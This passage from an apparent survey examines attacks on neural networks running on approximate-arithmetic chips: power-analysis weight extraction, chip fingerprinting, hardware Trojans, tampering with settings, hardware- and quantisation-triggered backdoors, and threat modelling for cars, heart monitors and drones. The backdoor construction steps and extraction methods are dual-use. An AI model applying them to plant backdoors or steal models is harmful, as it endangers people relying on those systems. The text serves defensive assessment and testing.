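A better implementation could make processing an unimportant pixel look the same as processing an important one, but Casalino and colleagues argue that skipping a pixel would still look different from processing it. The device never skips an important pixel, so a single skip shows that a pixel is unimportant. If the device skips unimportant pixels half the time, the chance that a given one goes 20 runs without a skip is about one in a million. They conclude that skipping pixels by importance is itself the weakness, however it is implemented.

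The same reasoning probably applies to other approximations that skip some of the work depending on the data, such as skipping multiplications by numbers near zero or stopping a sum early when it looks likely to be negative, because they make the chip's timing or power use depend on the values inside the network. A fixed approximate multiplier performs the same steps for every input, so it doesn't have this particular weakness.

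### Recovering a whole network

Recovering a few first-layer weights is much easier than copying a trained network. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker who observes the leak without noise, which is unrealistically favourable to the attacker, and counted the traces needed. It included the AES cipher, a standard target of power analysis, for comparison.

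| Target | Layers | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|---|
| AES key | – | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image classifier | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

The classifier figures are for a copy that is as accurate as the original. An exact copy of even a simple network can take more than 150,000 traces. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million, or about four days of recording at 30 images per second.

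Qaiss and colleagues give two reasons for the difficulty. First, as a neuron adds up its products, the running total grows and floating-point rounding discards the low-order bits of each new product, so several candidate weights lead to the same total. Second, the data varies less in the deeper layers, where many values are zero, and a weight that is always multiplied by zero leaves no trace of its value.

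Approximate multipliers could make it harder for an attacker to tell neighbouring weights apart, because a multiplier that drops low-order bits often returns the same product for both. But if two weights give the same product for every input, the attacker doesn't need to tell them apart to predict what the chip will do.

Even an incomplete copy of a network helps an attacker. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers they had recovered, retrained the rest and used the resulting network to make adversarial examples. These fooled the original more often than examples from a substitute trained from scratch, and the success rate tended to rise with each additional recovered layer. Full recovery under realistic conditions is still an unsolved problem, so a large network on a busy accelerator is fairly safe from this attack for now. A small network on a microcontroller, as in a simple wearable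 monitor, is much more exposed.

### Errors that identify a chip

Transistors on different chips of the same design vary slightly in speed. At normal voltage and clock speed this doesn't affect the results. If the voltage is too low or the clock too fast, the slowest paths fail first, and these differ from chip to chip. The errors can therefore be used to identify the chip.

Keshavarz and Holcomb (2017), in *Privacy Leakages in Approximate Adders*, simulated 50 chips for each of three common 32-bit adder designs. They shortened the clock period until 1% of results were wrong, gave every chip the same 40,000 random additions and compared the outputs. Two runs of the same chip should differ less than runs of different chips, even with the random noise they added to the gate delays.

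They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of runs from the same chip differs less than a randomly chosen pair from different chips, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect identification scores 1.

| Adder | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ripple carry | 0.99 |
| Carry lookahead | 0.89 |
| Han-Carlson | 0.81 |

Designers of approximate circuits often choose the ripple-carry adder because its accuracy falls gradually as the voltage drops, so the most popular choice was also the easiest to identify. Accepting more errors to save more energy also made the chips easier to identify.

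For a medical wearable, this could let someone link supposedly anonymous data to a particular device and its owner. However, the attacker in the simulation chose the inputs and saw every sum. A neural network adds up hundreds of products and may reveal only a label, so the fingerprint would be much fainter. According to Keshavarz and Holcomb, simplified circuits don't carry this risk because every chip of the same design makes the same errors.

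### Why designed-in error can hide tampering

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit. It usually stays inactive until a rare signal or sequence of inputs triggers it, so that ordinary tests don't reveal it. A chip company rarely does everything itself. It may buy circuit blocks from other firms, use outside design software and have the chip made in someone else's factory, and each of these steps gives someone a chance to insert a Trojan.

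An approximate multiplier may return a wrong product by design, so an error is not clear evidence of a fault or tampering, as it would be in an exact multiplier. Tampering is most likely to go unnoticed if the buyer checks only the error figures in the specification.

The multiplier Evo_1DMU has a worst-case error of 4,084 and a mean absolute error of about 426. If someone alters one correct entry in its product table so that the result is 3,000 too large, the mean absolute error rises by less than 0.05, the error rate is still 66.0% and the worst-case error doesn't change. The altered multiplier still meets its specification, but it now has an extra error that an attacker can exploit.

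A comparison with the full product table would find this change at once. It might miss a Trojan that activates only after a particular sequence of inputs, because the comparison tests each pair only once and in a fixed order. Chips run at lowered voltage have no fixed table to compare with.

Liu and colleagues also point out that many approximate circuits have extra control signals that could trigger a Trojan, and that the error-correction units often used with these circuits are targets too. In 2020, they still classed Trojans in approximate circuits as a potential threat for which there was no concrete evidence.

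Approximation also undermines a standard defence, buying the same circuit from several vendors and taking a majority vote on the outputs. *A Novel Method Against Hardware Trojans in Approximate Circuits* reports that voting fails because honest vendors' circuits make different errors. For example, when computing 3 × 3, two AMA5 arrays with different wiring return 11 and 7, and a Mitchell multiplier returns 8, so there is no majority even though all three are working as designed.

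In *A Novel Use of Approximate Circuits to Thwart Hardware Trojan Insertion*, Martin, Entrena and colleagues (2018) proposed using approximate circuits to help prevent hardware Trojans.

### Tampered adders and the cost of detection

Yellu, Monjur and colleagues (2020), in *Security Threats and Countermeasures for Approximate Arithmetic Computing*, studied two kinds of tampering in simulated circuits. The first kind alters the connections between circuit blocks. In their example, a Trojan swaps the lowest exponent bit and the highest mantissa bit of a floating-point number. If the two bits differ, the number becomes a third to a half larger or a quarter to a third smaller. The second kind alters the adder's logic so that it passes on a carry too often or too rarely.

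They proposed a separate detector for each. The first, an input integrity check, looks for data that changed on its way into the adder. The second, which they call exclusive logic, uses the designed error as a signature. It picks an input pattern for which the exact and approximate adders give different results, and raises an alert if the circuit doesn't give the approximate one. For the AMA5 cell, such a pattern would be A = 0, B = 1 and carry-in = 1. An exact adder carries 1 and AMA5 carries 0, so a carry of 1 would show that someone had changed the cell.

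| | Input integrity check | Exclusive logic |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering it detects | Altered connections | Altered adder logic |
| Detection | Missed 0.08% to 0.22% of attacks | Simplest version caught 67% of excess carries and 100% of missing ones |
| Extra area for a 64-bit approximate adder | 120% | 2.8% to 6.8% |
| Extra dynamic power | 59% | Up to 1.5% |

The paper's abstract gives a failure rate below 0.22% and overheads of at most 6.8% in area and 1.5% in power, but these figures belong to different detectors. The integrity check, which has the low failure rate, more than doubled the adder's area and used far more power than the approximation had saved. Yellu and colleagues expect the relative overhead to fall for larger circuits, since a one-bit adder has only a few gates.

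Exclusive logic has low overhead because it checks so little. A version that also checks the Sum bit reached 100% detection in one of the researchers' tests, but any such detector can miss a change that affects other input patterns. Two of the researchers later acknowledged a more basic limit in *Securing Approximate Computing Systems via Obfuscating Approximate-Precise Boundary* (Yellu and Yu, 2022): the method suits only small arithmetic blocks and can't stop an attacker who replaces the whole block with a malicious one.

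### Tampering with the settings

Most approximate systems also contain exact parts, and an attacker may be able to target the boundary between the two without changing the arithmetic. Yellu and Yu describe three such boundaries: which bits of a number the chip treats approximately, which data it stores or processes approximately, and the threshold at which it switches between modes.

In attacks on a 16-bit adder made of one approximate 4-bit block and three exact ones, moving any of the boundaries between blocks raised the error rate more than altering the approximate block's logic. That makes sense because the approximate block handles only the four lowest bits, while a moved boundary can introduce errors in the higher ones.

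The proposed defence makes the boundaries harder to find by hiding the quality measure that controls the switch, replacing the single threshold with two, and choosing at random between several approximate circuits. It can add as little as 6% to area and 8% to power, but the random choice makes failures harder to reproduce.

Several recent designs have adjustable approximation, including Elias's multiplier and the processor by Kumar and colleagues. If a device relies on this feature to repeat critical classifications in exact mode, the control that selects the mode needs protection. If an attacker can keep the device in approximate mode, the second classification repeats the first one's error and seems to confirm it.

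Memory has similar weak points. Liu and colleagues describe how an attacker could make approximate DRAM lose more bits than the designer allowed by tampering with its refresh counter. They also show an image produced with a logarithmic multiplier whose accuracy depends on a number in a register. Changing that number from 6 to 2 visibly spoils the image without altering the multiplier's circuit.

### Malicious parts in the design library

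Designers usually rely on synthesis software to pick combinations of approximate adders and multipliers from a library to meet targets for accuracy and power. *On the (In)security of Approximate Computing Synthesis* (Sheikh Ariful Islam, 2019) considers what happens if some of the library's parts contain Trojans. The software doesn't check for security, so it will choose a malicious part that meets its targets.

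Approximation gives an attacker leeway to insert a hardware Trojan. If an application tolerates more error than the circuit produces, the Trojan can add some error without exceeding that tolerance. It can also draw some of the power that the circuit leaves unused in its budget.

Islam tested this with Trojans in two signal-processing circuits, a Fourier transform and a digital filter. The Trojans sent the circuits' secret coefficients to the output when a particular sequence of inputs arrived. They increased power use by less than 2% and caused no additional errors, so an accuracy check alone would not have detected them.

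These were digital filters, not neural networks, but a filter, much like a neuron, multiplies inputs by fixed numbers and adds up the products. So a similar Trojan in an accelerator could plausibly leak weights.

Islam also proposed a way to find the Trojans without a trusted copy of the circuit to compare against. The method ranks the finished designs by error, looks for signal paths that meet their timing where approximate paths would be expected to miss it, and tests the parts on those paths. It was right 90% of the time on average, with 8% false positives and 2% false negatives. The evaluation covered only two kinds of circuit, with ten versions of each, so these rates are a rough indication at best.

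### Networks altered to fail on chosen hardware

An attacker without access to the chip may still be able to alter the network, for instance by publishing a pretrained model for others to download. Such an attacker can build in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour usually triggered by a pattern in the input. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) used the hardware as the trigger instead, so that a chosen image gets the right label on one processor and a wrong label on another.

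One attack relies on the order in which processors add floating-point numbers. In one test, Nvidia's A100 and H100 processors each squared 10,000 numbers equal to 0.01 and added the results, which should give exactly 1. The A100 returned about 0.99999994 and the H100 about 0.99999905. Such differences almost never change a label, because few images are close enough to a decision boundary.

The attack first retrains the network slightly to move a decision boundary very close to the chosen image. It then makes small changes that affect the rounding, such as reordering the weights or flipping five bits, until two processors give the image different labels. The rest of the network stays nearly the same. This method works on standard pretrained classifiers, whereas the earlier hardware-dependent backdoors of Szász and colleagues needed purpose-built neurons.

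Möller and colleagues tested three ImageNet classifiers on five Nvidia configurations: an H100, an A100, an A100 divided into virtual processors, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000. They attacked 100 randomly chosen images for each pair. The two A100 configurations gave bit-for-bit identical results on ResNet-18, so no backdoor was possible there. For all other pairs, the attack succeeded more than 94% of the time, and the altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

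Making a network fail on only one configuration was harder, with success rates between 64% and 99%. Adding more images to the same network was harder still. The attack succeeded more than half the time with up to four images but became ineffective with five.

### Which defences worked

Möller and colleagues tried four defences.

| Defence | Backdoors that still worked |
|---|---|
| Adding tiny noise to the input | Most, until the noise exceeded about 1,000 rounding steps |
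| Processing images in batches of varying size | Near 100%, 50%, 20% or 0%, depending on the case |
| Switching from 32-bit to mixed precision | About 25% (ViT), 20% (EfficientNet), 10% (ResNet) |
| One step of additional training on clean data | 6% (ViT), 0.3% (ResNet), 0% (EfficientNet) |

After three training steps, fewer than 1% of the backdoors survived in any of the networks. Möller and colleagues therefore recommend retraining a downloaded model before using it.

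The noise result also shows that these backdoors are fragile. For a pixel brightness just below 1, a thousand 32-bit rounding steps add up to about 0.00006, or a sixty-fifth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Two photographs of the same scene from the same camera will differ by much more. The backdoors are therefore a far greater threat to systems that process a file supplied by the attacker than to a car that films a road sign.

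### Larger errors and quantisation

All of these tests used ordinary graphics processors. Nobody appears to have built such a backdoor for a chip with approximate multipliers, so any conclusion about those chips is an inference, but the margin condition suggests that these chips would make the attack easier. If the hardware changes each class score by at most $e$, it can flip the label only when the margin is at most $2e$. The two processors in the example above disagreed by about one part in a million, while an uncorrected Mitchell multiplication can be off by one part in nine. With a larger $e$, the attacker could place the image farther from the boundary, and the backdoor might then survive camera noise and perhaps some retraining.

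The attacker would need to know the chip's arithmetic, or have a chip to test on. Errors that change from run to run would make the backdoor unreliable. A manufacturer that retrains the network to suit its approximate chip might remove the backdoor without noticing it.

Quantisation alone can activate some backdoors. This is closer to the effect of approximate hardware than a change in the order of addition is, because rounding to 8 bits changes the weights far more than reordering changes a sum. Möller and colleagues cite two earlier demonstrations, by Hong and colleagues (2021) and by Ma and colleagues (2023), who targeted commercial deep-learning frameworks.

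This can happen in a single neuron. Suppose it has ten inputs equal to 1, ten weights of 0.06 and a constant $b$ of −0.8. Its total is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which the function $\Phi$ turns into zero, so the neuron is inactive. If the chip stores weights in steps of 0.1, it rounds each 0.06 to 0.1. The total is then 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the neuron becomes active. An attacker who knows how the chip rounds can choose weights that are harmless at full precision but harmful once rounded.

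Testing the 32-bit network reveals nothing about such a neuron, and testing the quantised version might reveal it only if the inputs activate the backdoor. Comparing the two versions' labels would not easily expose it either, because quantisation also changes the labels of many ordinary images. In the ResNet50 test by Hao and colleagues, an attacker's chosen image would have been hidden among more than 2,400 ordinary images whose labels also changed. A chip with larger arithmetic errors would probably change even more.

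## Choosing a threat model for approximate hardware

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Studies of approximate hardware name their threat models inconsistently, using one name for different models and several names for the same model. The problem extends beyond approximate hardware. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) complain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on AI, that papers in the field routinely can't be compared because they don't share assumptions or methods.

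### The attackers in published work

The table below covers the adversarial-example studies, the tampering study by Yellu and Yu, and three secure accelerator designs from one research group: *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (Xuan, Fu and colleagues, 2026). "In tests" means the written threat model doesn't specify whether the attacker has this knowledge, but the attacker had it in the experiment. A dash means the question doesn't apply.

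| Attacker | Architecture | Weights | Training data | That the chip is approximate | Which approximation | The individual chip's errors | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesmi and colleagues, transferability | Yes | Yes | Not stated | No | No | No | Alter inputs |
| Guesmi and colleagues, black-box | No | No | Not stated | No | No | No | Alter inputs, query |
| Guesmi and colleagues, white-box | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Alter inputs, query |
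| Siddique and Hoque, partial knowledge | Yes | In tests | Not stated | No | No | No | Alter inputs |
| Siddique and Hoque, no knowledge | No | No | Not stated | No | No | No | Alter inputs |
| Ahmad and colleagues, partial knowledge | Yes | In tests | Not stated | No | No | No | Alter inputs |
| Xuan and colleagues, all three papers | Not stated | Only encrypted | Not stated | – | – | – | Read and alter off-chip memory |
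| Yellu and Yu | – | – | – | Yes | Partly | Not stated | Tamper with settings |

The white-box attacker knows the individual chip's errors only because the multiplier is deterministic and makes the same errors on every chip. An undervolted chip's errors are much harder to learn, because the attacker would probably have to test the victim's own device.

Some researchers tested attackers that were stronger than the ones they described. Guesmi and colleagues give the example of a transfer attacker who correctly guesses that a digit reader uses LeNet-5. That person would know the architecture but not the trained weights, which the attacker in the experiment had. Ahmad and colleagues write that their attacker doesn't know the spiking network's firing threshold or number of time steps, but in their published algorithm the attacker's network and the target share both settings.

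### One attacker under five names

The partial-knowledge attacker of Siddique and Hoque is nearly the same as the transferability attacker of Guesmi and colleagues. The main difference is that Siddique and Hoque's target also computes with 8-bit numbers, so their attacker is wrong about both the number format and the multiplier.

Siddique and Hoque compare the partial-knowledge attacker to the black-box attacker in the earlier paper. The two are a poor match because the black-box attacker can query the device but doesn't have the network, whereas the partial-knowledge attacker has the network but no contact with the device before the attack.

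Armeniakos and colleagues recognise only white-box attackers, who know the training data, weights and architecture, and black-box attackers, who know nothing about the model. An attacker who knows all three but not the chip's arithmetic would count as white-box. In the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, the same attacker is best described as gray-box, but white-box is also defensible because the taxonomy doesn't list arithmetic among the things a white-box attacker knows. Yellu and Yu use "gray box" differently, for a hardware system whose specification the assembly staff know without knowing every detail of its design.

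A safety assessment should describe the attacker in a sentence instead of relying on a label. One such sentence is "The attacker has the architecture and weights, assumes exact 8-bit multiplication, and sends no queries to the device."

### Secure chips and robust networks

The three papers by Xuan and colleagues treat the accelerator as trusted and everything outside it as hostile. The attacker can read, change or replay any data that passes between the chip and its main memory. The chip therefore encrypts the data and attaches a message authentication code, a short tag computed from the data with a secret key. If anyone alters the data, the tag no longer matches.

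The threat models in all three papers exclude power measurements, electromagnetic measurements and adversarial examples. The February 2026 paper excludes adversarial examples even though its introduction mentions carefully crafted changes to inputs as a threat to accelerators in high-stakes uses. The papers share a lead author, so they are evidence of one group's practice, but they cite earlier work for the same threat model, which suggests a wider convention.

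This is a reasonable division of labour, since encrypting memory can't stop someone from putting a sticker on a road sign. But a buyer may assume that a "secure accelerator" protects against more than it does. Kumar and colleagues present their approximate processor as secure because it checks a signature before running the network and mixes pseudo-random noise into the output. The signature shows who requested the computation, not whether the image is genuine. The noise comes from a 4-bit shift register, which has at most 15 useful states before it repeats, so it is unlikely to delay a determined attacker for long.

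The adversarial-example studies have the opposite gap, because their attackers never open the device. Physical access still matters to these studies, since a black-box attacker who uses it to steal the weights becomes much stronger. Qaiss and colleagues connected the two problems by using partly recovered networks to build better adversarial examples.

Memory protection can also conflict with approximation. Relaxed-refresh memory loses some bits by design, and a single lost bit makes the authentication check fail. Encryption alone would tolerate these errors, because in the mode Xuan and colleagues use, a flipped bit in the encrypted data flips only the same bit after decryption. A designer who wants both savings and protection would have to leave the approximate bits out of the integrity check, and an attacker could then change those bits undetected.

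### Where these attacks fit in the NIST taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive AI by six attacker capabilities: control of the training data, the model, the test inputs and the source code; the ability to query the model; and limits on control over labels. None of these covers measuring a chip or altering its circuits. They leave attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity, though they mention electromagnetic side channels as a way to extract a model.

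| Attack on an approximate chip | Closest NIST class | Capability in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Altered road sign | Evasion | Control of test inputs |
| Substitute trained on the device's answers | Black-box evasion | Query access |
| Network altered to fail on the chip | Supply-chain model poisoning | Model control |
| Weights recovered from power use | Model extraction | No capability for measurement |
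| Altered multiplier | Left to traditional cybersecurity | None |

The taxonomy also excludes design flaws that cause inaccuracy without an attacker. This boundary is awkward for approximate hardware. If a chip with Siddique and Hoque's multiplier M9 misreads a faded image, the error counts as evasion when someone faded the image on purpose but falls outside the taxonomy when haze did. A safety team has to make sure that somebody still tests for errors caused by haze.

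Vassilev and colleagues come closest to discussing approximate hardware in their passage on quantised models. They warn that these models inherit the weaknesses of the originals and that reduced precision can amplify errors, and they advise organisations to keep monitoring the models after deployment.

### The case for assuming that the attacker knows the arithmetic

Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an enemy will get hold of the machine, so only the key can stay secret. A multiplier's design is a particularly bad secret to rely on, because a manufacturer can replace a leaked key or update a network's weights in software, but it can't change the multiplier in a chip it has already sold.

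A buyer with a development board for the chip could probably read out the multiplier's whole product table. The buyer loads a layer in which each neuron has one non-zero weight, so that each output is a single product $M(w,x)$. This assumes the multiplier returns zero when the weight is zero. Xuan and colleagues model a phone processor as a 32 × 32 grid of processing elements. If such a chip outputs 32 products per pass, reading all 65,536 takes 2,048 passes, or well under a second of computing. Many chips round their outputs to 8 bits, so the buyer may need to repeat the passes with different scaling.

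An attacker usually can't run their own network on a finished product, but they can still identify its multiplier from the labels it outputs. Suppose the attacker has the weights of the product's network and a list of 600 published multiplier designs. They simulate every design offline and look for images on which the designs produce different labels. If each chosen image rules out half of the remaining designs, ten queries are enough, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Ten is an optimistic estimate, because real images won't split the list so evenly and several designs may give the same labels on every image the attacker has. The attack also fails if the manufacturer designed its own multiplier or if the errors change between runs.

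An attacker who never learns the hardware's arithmetic may still lose little. In the worked example with a random gradient error, the exact network's gradient gave 89% of the full effect. A defence that depends on the attacker not knowing the arithmetic would give up a lot of certainty for a small, temporary advantage.

### The case for weaker assumptions

The opposing argument is that researchers test against attackers who hardly exist. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, in "Real attackers don't compute gradients", looked for real attackers who compute gradients and couldn't identify one.

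Vassilev and colleagues describe a case study in which a commercial detector of phishing pages marked 4,600 samples as uncertain, and researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. Attacks on the face-recognition service ID.me were similarly crude. In the second half of 2020, the service found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else.

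Attackers often lack access to the model too. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see the gradients of a deployed network-intrusion detector, and that such detectors aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries. It argues that most defences against gradient attacks therefore use a lot of resources for little benefit in that field.

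Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticised defence papers for studying "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Much of the work on approximate multipliers fits that description. For example, a perturbation limit of ε = 0.2 on every pixel of a digit doesn't correspond to any particular attacker's goals or abilities.

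Unrealistic threat models can also draw effort away from better protection. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and finds that many wouldn't have achieved a plausible attacker's goals, or that the defender could have reduced the risk with ordinary measures outside machine learning. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on evaluations of deployed systems, notes that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples. A manufacturer that spends its whole security budget on the classifier may leave software updates unprotected.

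### How far the evidence on real attackers goes

Most of this evidence comes from phishing, fraud and network intrusion, where attackers want money and can easily try again. It is weak evidence about attackers who want to cause a crash. Investigators also find attacks more easily when the attacker leaves thousands of samples than when a single sign fools a few cars.

An attacker without gradients can still search for an attack that works. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker who follows the same strategy as a gradient attack, but picks candidate changes at random and keeps the best. This takes more attempts but may achieve the same result. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) notes that gradient-free optimisation alone often breaks a defence. The benchmark measures how well AI agents break published defences without human help, and an attacker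 who can hand the work to an agent needs less skill than the attackers in the older case studies had.

Some approximate chips are more vulnerable than exact ones to some of the simple methods that real attackers have been found to use. Fading an image requires no knowledge of the network, and it did far more damage to M9 than to the exact multiplier. An assessor who accepts that real attackers crop, blur and fade images should test those changes first, rather than conclude that the chip needs less testing.

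### A default: strong knowledge, realistic access

Assessors can resolve much of the dispute by treating the attacker's knowledge and access separately. By default, they should assume that the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the multiplier. The manufacturer already has all three, so testing under this assumption requires little more than computing time. If the manufacturer assumes the attacker knows less and is wrong, it can't repair the chips it has sold.

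The attacker's abilities in the threat model should depend on the product. An attacker who can only put stickers on signs shouldn't be able to change every pixel by an exact amount. One who owns the device should have unlimited queries and power measurements, because nobody can stop an owner from making them. For a chip with random errors, the attacker should know how often each error occurs, but should know a particular chip's errors only if they could plausibly have held that chip.

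Weaker attackers are still worth testing against. A chip that fails against someone who knows nothing about approximate computing has a more urgent problem than one that fails only against an expert with the product table.

### A car's camera system

Suppose a car uses an approximate chip to recognise road signs. An attacker can buy the same model or take the camera unit from a scrapped car. That gives them the chip and, unless the manufacturer encrypts the memory, probably the network. Many cars show the recognised speed limit on the dashboard, so an owner can hold printed signs in front of the camera and read off the labels for as long as they like.

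On the victim's car, the attacker controls only what is in front of the camera. The changes must be printable and work at different distances, angles and light levels. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 40 metres before a sign in 2.9 seconds, or about 86 frames at 30 frames per second. The sign looks four times as wide at 10 metres as at 40, so the chip multiplies different numbers in nearly every frame. An attack that pushes the margin far below zero might keep working across those frames, but one that depends on a few unusual entries in the product table probably would not.

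Limiting how much each pixel can change makes no sense for stickers, which can turn black into white but cover only part of the sign. On a 32 × 32 greyscale image, a sticker over a tenth of the area can change about 102 pixels by the full range, which is about 10 in the $L_2$ norm. This is five times the largest budget Siddique and Hoque tested. The assessor should instead limit the sticker's area and average the attack over many views of the sign, a method Vassilev and colleagues list as expectation over transformation.

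A car could miss a stop sign and crash, unless the driver, a map or another sensor catches the mistake. With a deterministic multiplier, one altered sign could affect every car with the same chip and software. An attacker could also remove the sign, which needs no machine learning, but human drivers would notice a missing sign sooner than a few innocent-looking stickers.

### A wearable heart monitor

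Suppose a chest patch classifies heart rhythms on a small chip and sends alerts to a phone. Nearly all published tests of approximate multipliers use images, so this case depends more on reasoning. An attacker can buy the same patch, and a network this small is a realistic target for power analysis, so it is fair to assume that the attacker has full knowledge.

A stranger's heart signal is much harder to access, because the attacker would need to touch the electrodes or break into the device. If the radio link is badly protected, forging or blocking the alert is easier than building an adversarial example, and the remedy is to authenticate the messages. The wearer is best placed to alter the signal, and might want to hide a rhythm disorder to keep a pilot's licence or fake one for an insurance claim.

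A wearer could add a small voltage at the electrodes. The added signal has to work wherever it falls in the recording, because the wearer doesn't know when the chip starts each analysis window. It must also look natural if a doctor may review the trace. The assessor should set the limit on the added voltage in millivolts, then convert it to the chip's digital levels. If 256 levels cover 5 millivolts, one level is about 0.02 millivolts, and a change of 0.1 millivolts is about five levels.

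Slow electrode drift is worth testing separately. Much of a heart trace is nearly flat, so drift moves many samples to the same new value, much as fading an image of a digit does to its background pixels. A multiplier like M9 might therefore fail under drift even without an attacker.

A missed disorder can delay treatment, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary tests. Ordinary accuracy probably matters more than resistance to attacks. If 2,000 of 100,000 wearers have a disorder and the approximate chip detects 92% of them instead of 95%, it misses 60 more people. A manufacturer shouldn't accept that loss to resist an attack that perhaps one wearer will ever try.

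### A drone with a third-party model

Suppose a company buys an inspection drone and installs a person-detection network from another supplier so that the drone doesn't land on anyone. The attacker may be the supplier, one of its employees, or someone who replaced the file on the download server. This attacker knows the network's architecture, weights and training data better than the buyer does, and can find out from the drone's specifications which chip it uses and buy the same chip.

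It would be a serious mistake here to assume that the attacker doesn't know the arithmetic, because the arithmetic can itself trigger the attack. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which common quantisation methods turned an apparently harmless language model into a harmful one. They also write that backdoor attacks need control of both the training data and the test inputs, but a network that becomes unsafe just by running on a certain chip would need no altered input.

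No perturbation budget limits this attacker. If they use a visible trigger, it can be a large pattern painted on a roof, as long as the buyer's test images don't contain it. The drone might then fail to detect a person below it and injure them. Because the flaw is in the network, every drone with the same network file and chip could fail on the same day.

Testing with adversarial examples built on the exact network would do little to find such a backdoor. The buyer should check that the file is the one the supplier signed, retrain the network briefly on trusted data, and compare its outputs on the actual chip with those of the exact version. These steps do not guarantee that the network is free of backdoors, and Vassilev and colleagues call the design of models that withstand supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem.

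### A minimum test plan

The following tests would cover attackers who alter inputs. A product like the drone also needs the supply-chain checks, and any product an attacker can hold needs tests for leaks and tampering.

1. Run the same trained weights as an exact 8-bit network and an approximate one. Record which test images each labels correctly without an attack.
2. Apply simple changes that need no knowledge of the network, such as fading, blur, brightness shifts, noise and small stickers.
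3. Build adversarial examples on the exact network and present them to both. Let PGD use all its steps, and raise the Carlini-Wagner confidence parameter $\kappa$ until success on the approximate network stops rising or the budget runs out.
4. Attack the approximate network itself, with the true product table in the forward pass and exact multiplication in the backward pass. Average the gradient over many runs if the errors are random.
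5. Attack it again without gradients, using only its scores or labels.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 over a range of budgets, from zero up to one at which accuracy falls to the level of guessing.
7. Repeat the most damaging attacks on several physical chips.

Step 4 is the adaptive attack. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) quotes the standard definition: an adaptive attack is designed around the specific details of a defence to try to disprove its claims. Running a fixed list of well-known attacks and reporting the worst result doesn't meet that definition. The paper also argues that the gradient-free attacks in step 5 fall within a white-box threat model, contrary to a common objection, because anyone who can compute a gradient can ignore it and use only the loss. For step 5, about 1,000 queries per image is a sensible starting point, because Vassilev and colleagues report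 that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer.

An image should count as robust only if it survives every attack at that budget, including the transferred ones. Otherwise, an attacker with full access can appear to do worse than one without it. Step 6 is another check on the attacks. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image plain grey, so if a network still scores well at that budget, the attack is faulty.

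For network $n$, let $A_n(\varepsilon)$ be its accuracy under the worst combination of attacks. The loss from its own clean accuracy, and the extra loss due to approximation, are

$$L_n(\varepsilon) = A_n(0) - A_n(\varepsilon), \qquad D(\varepsilon) = L_{\text{approx}}(\varepsilon) - L_{\text{exact}}(\varepsilon)$$

In Siddique and Hoque's PGD results at a budget of 0.20, the exact network lost 39 points and the network with multiplier M8 lost 66, so $D$ is 27. The gap between their scores under attack is 35 points, but eight of those points were there before the attack.

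The loss of accuracy alone can mislead in the other direction, because a network that only guesses shows no loss under attack. The most heavily approximated spiking network that Ahmad and colleagues tested scored 10% both with and without an attack, so its loss was zero. A report should therefore give both accuracies next to the loss, and repeat the comparison on the images that both networks label correctly without an attack.

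The number of test images limits how small a difference in accuracy the test can detect. At an accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points for 64 images and 3 points for 1,000. Supporting a claim that approximation gains or loses a few points takes at least 1,000 images.

Engineers should begin testing the physical chip by feeding it the image files directly and comparing its outputs with the simulation's. If the chip is deterministic, any mismatch means the simulation is wrong or the chip is faulty, and they have to resolve it before relying on the simulated attacks. They can then repeat the attacks through the real camera or electrodes, at the highest and lowest operating temperatures. If the chip makes random errors, they need to run each image many times and report the share of runs that failed. A software update that changes the weights also changes the margins, so they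 have to start the tests again.
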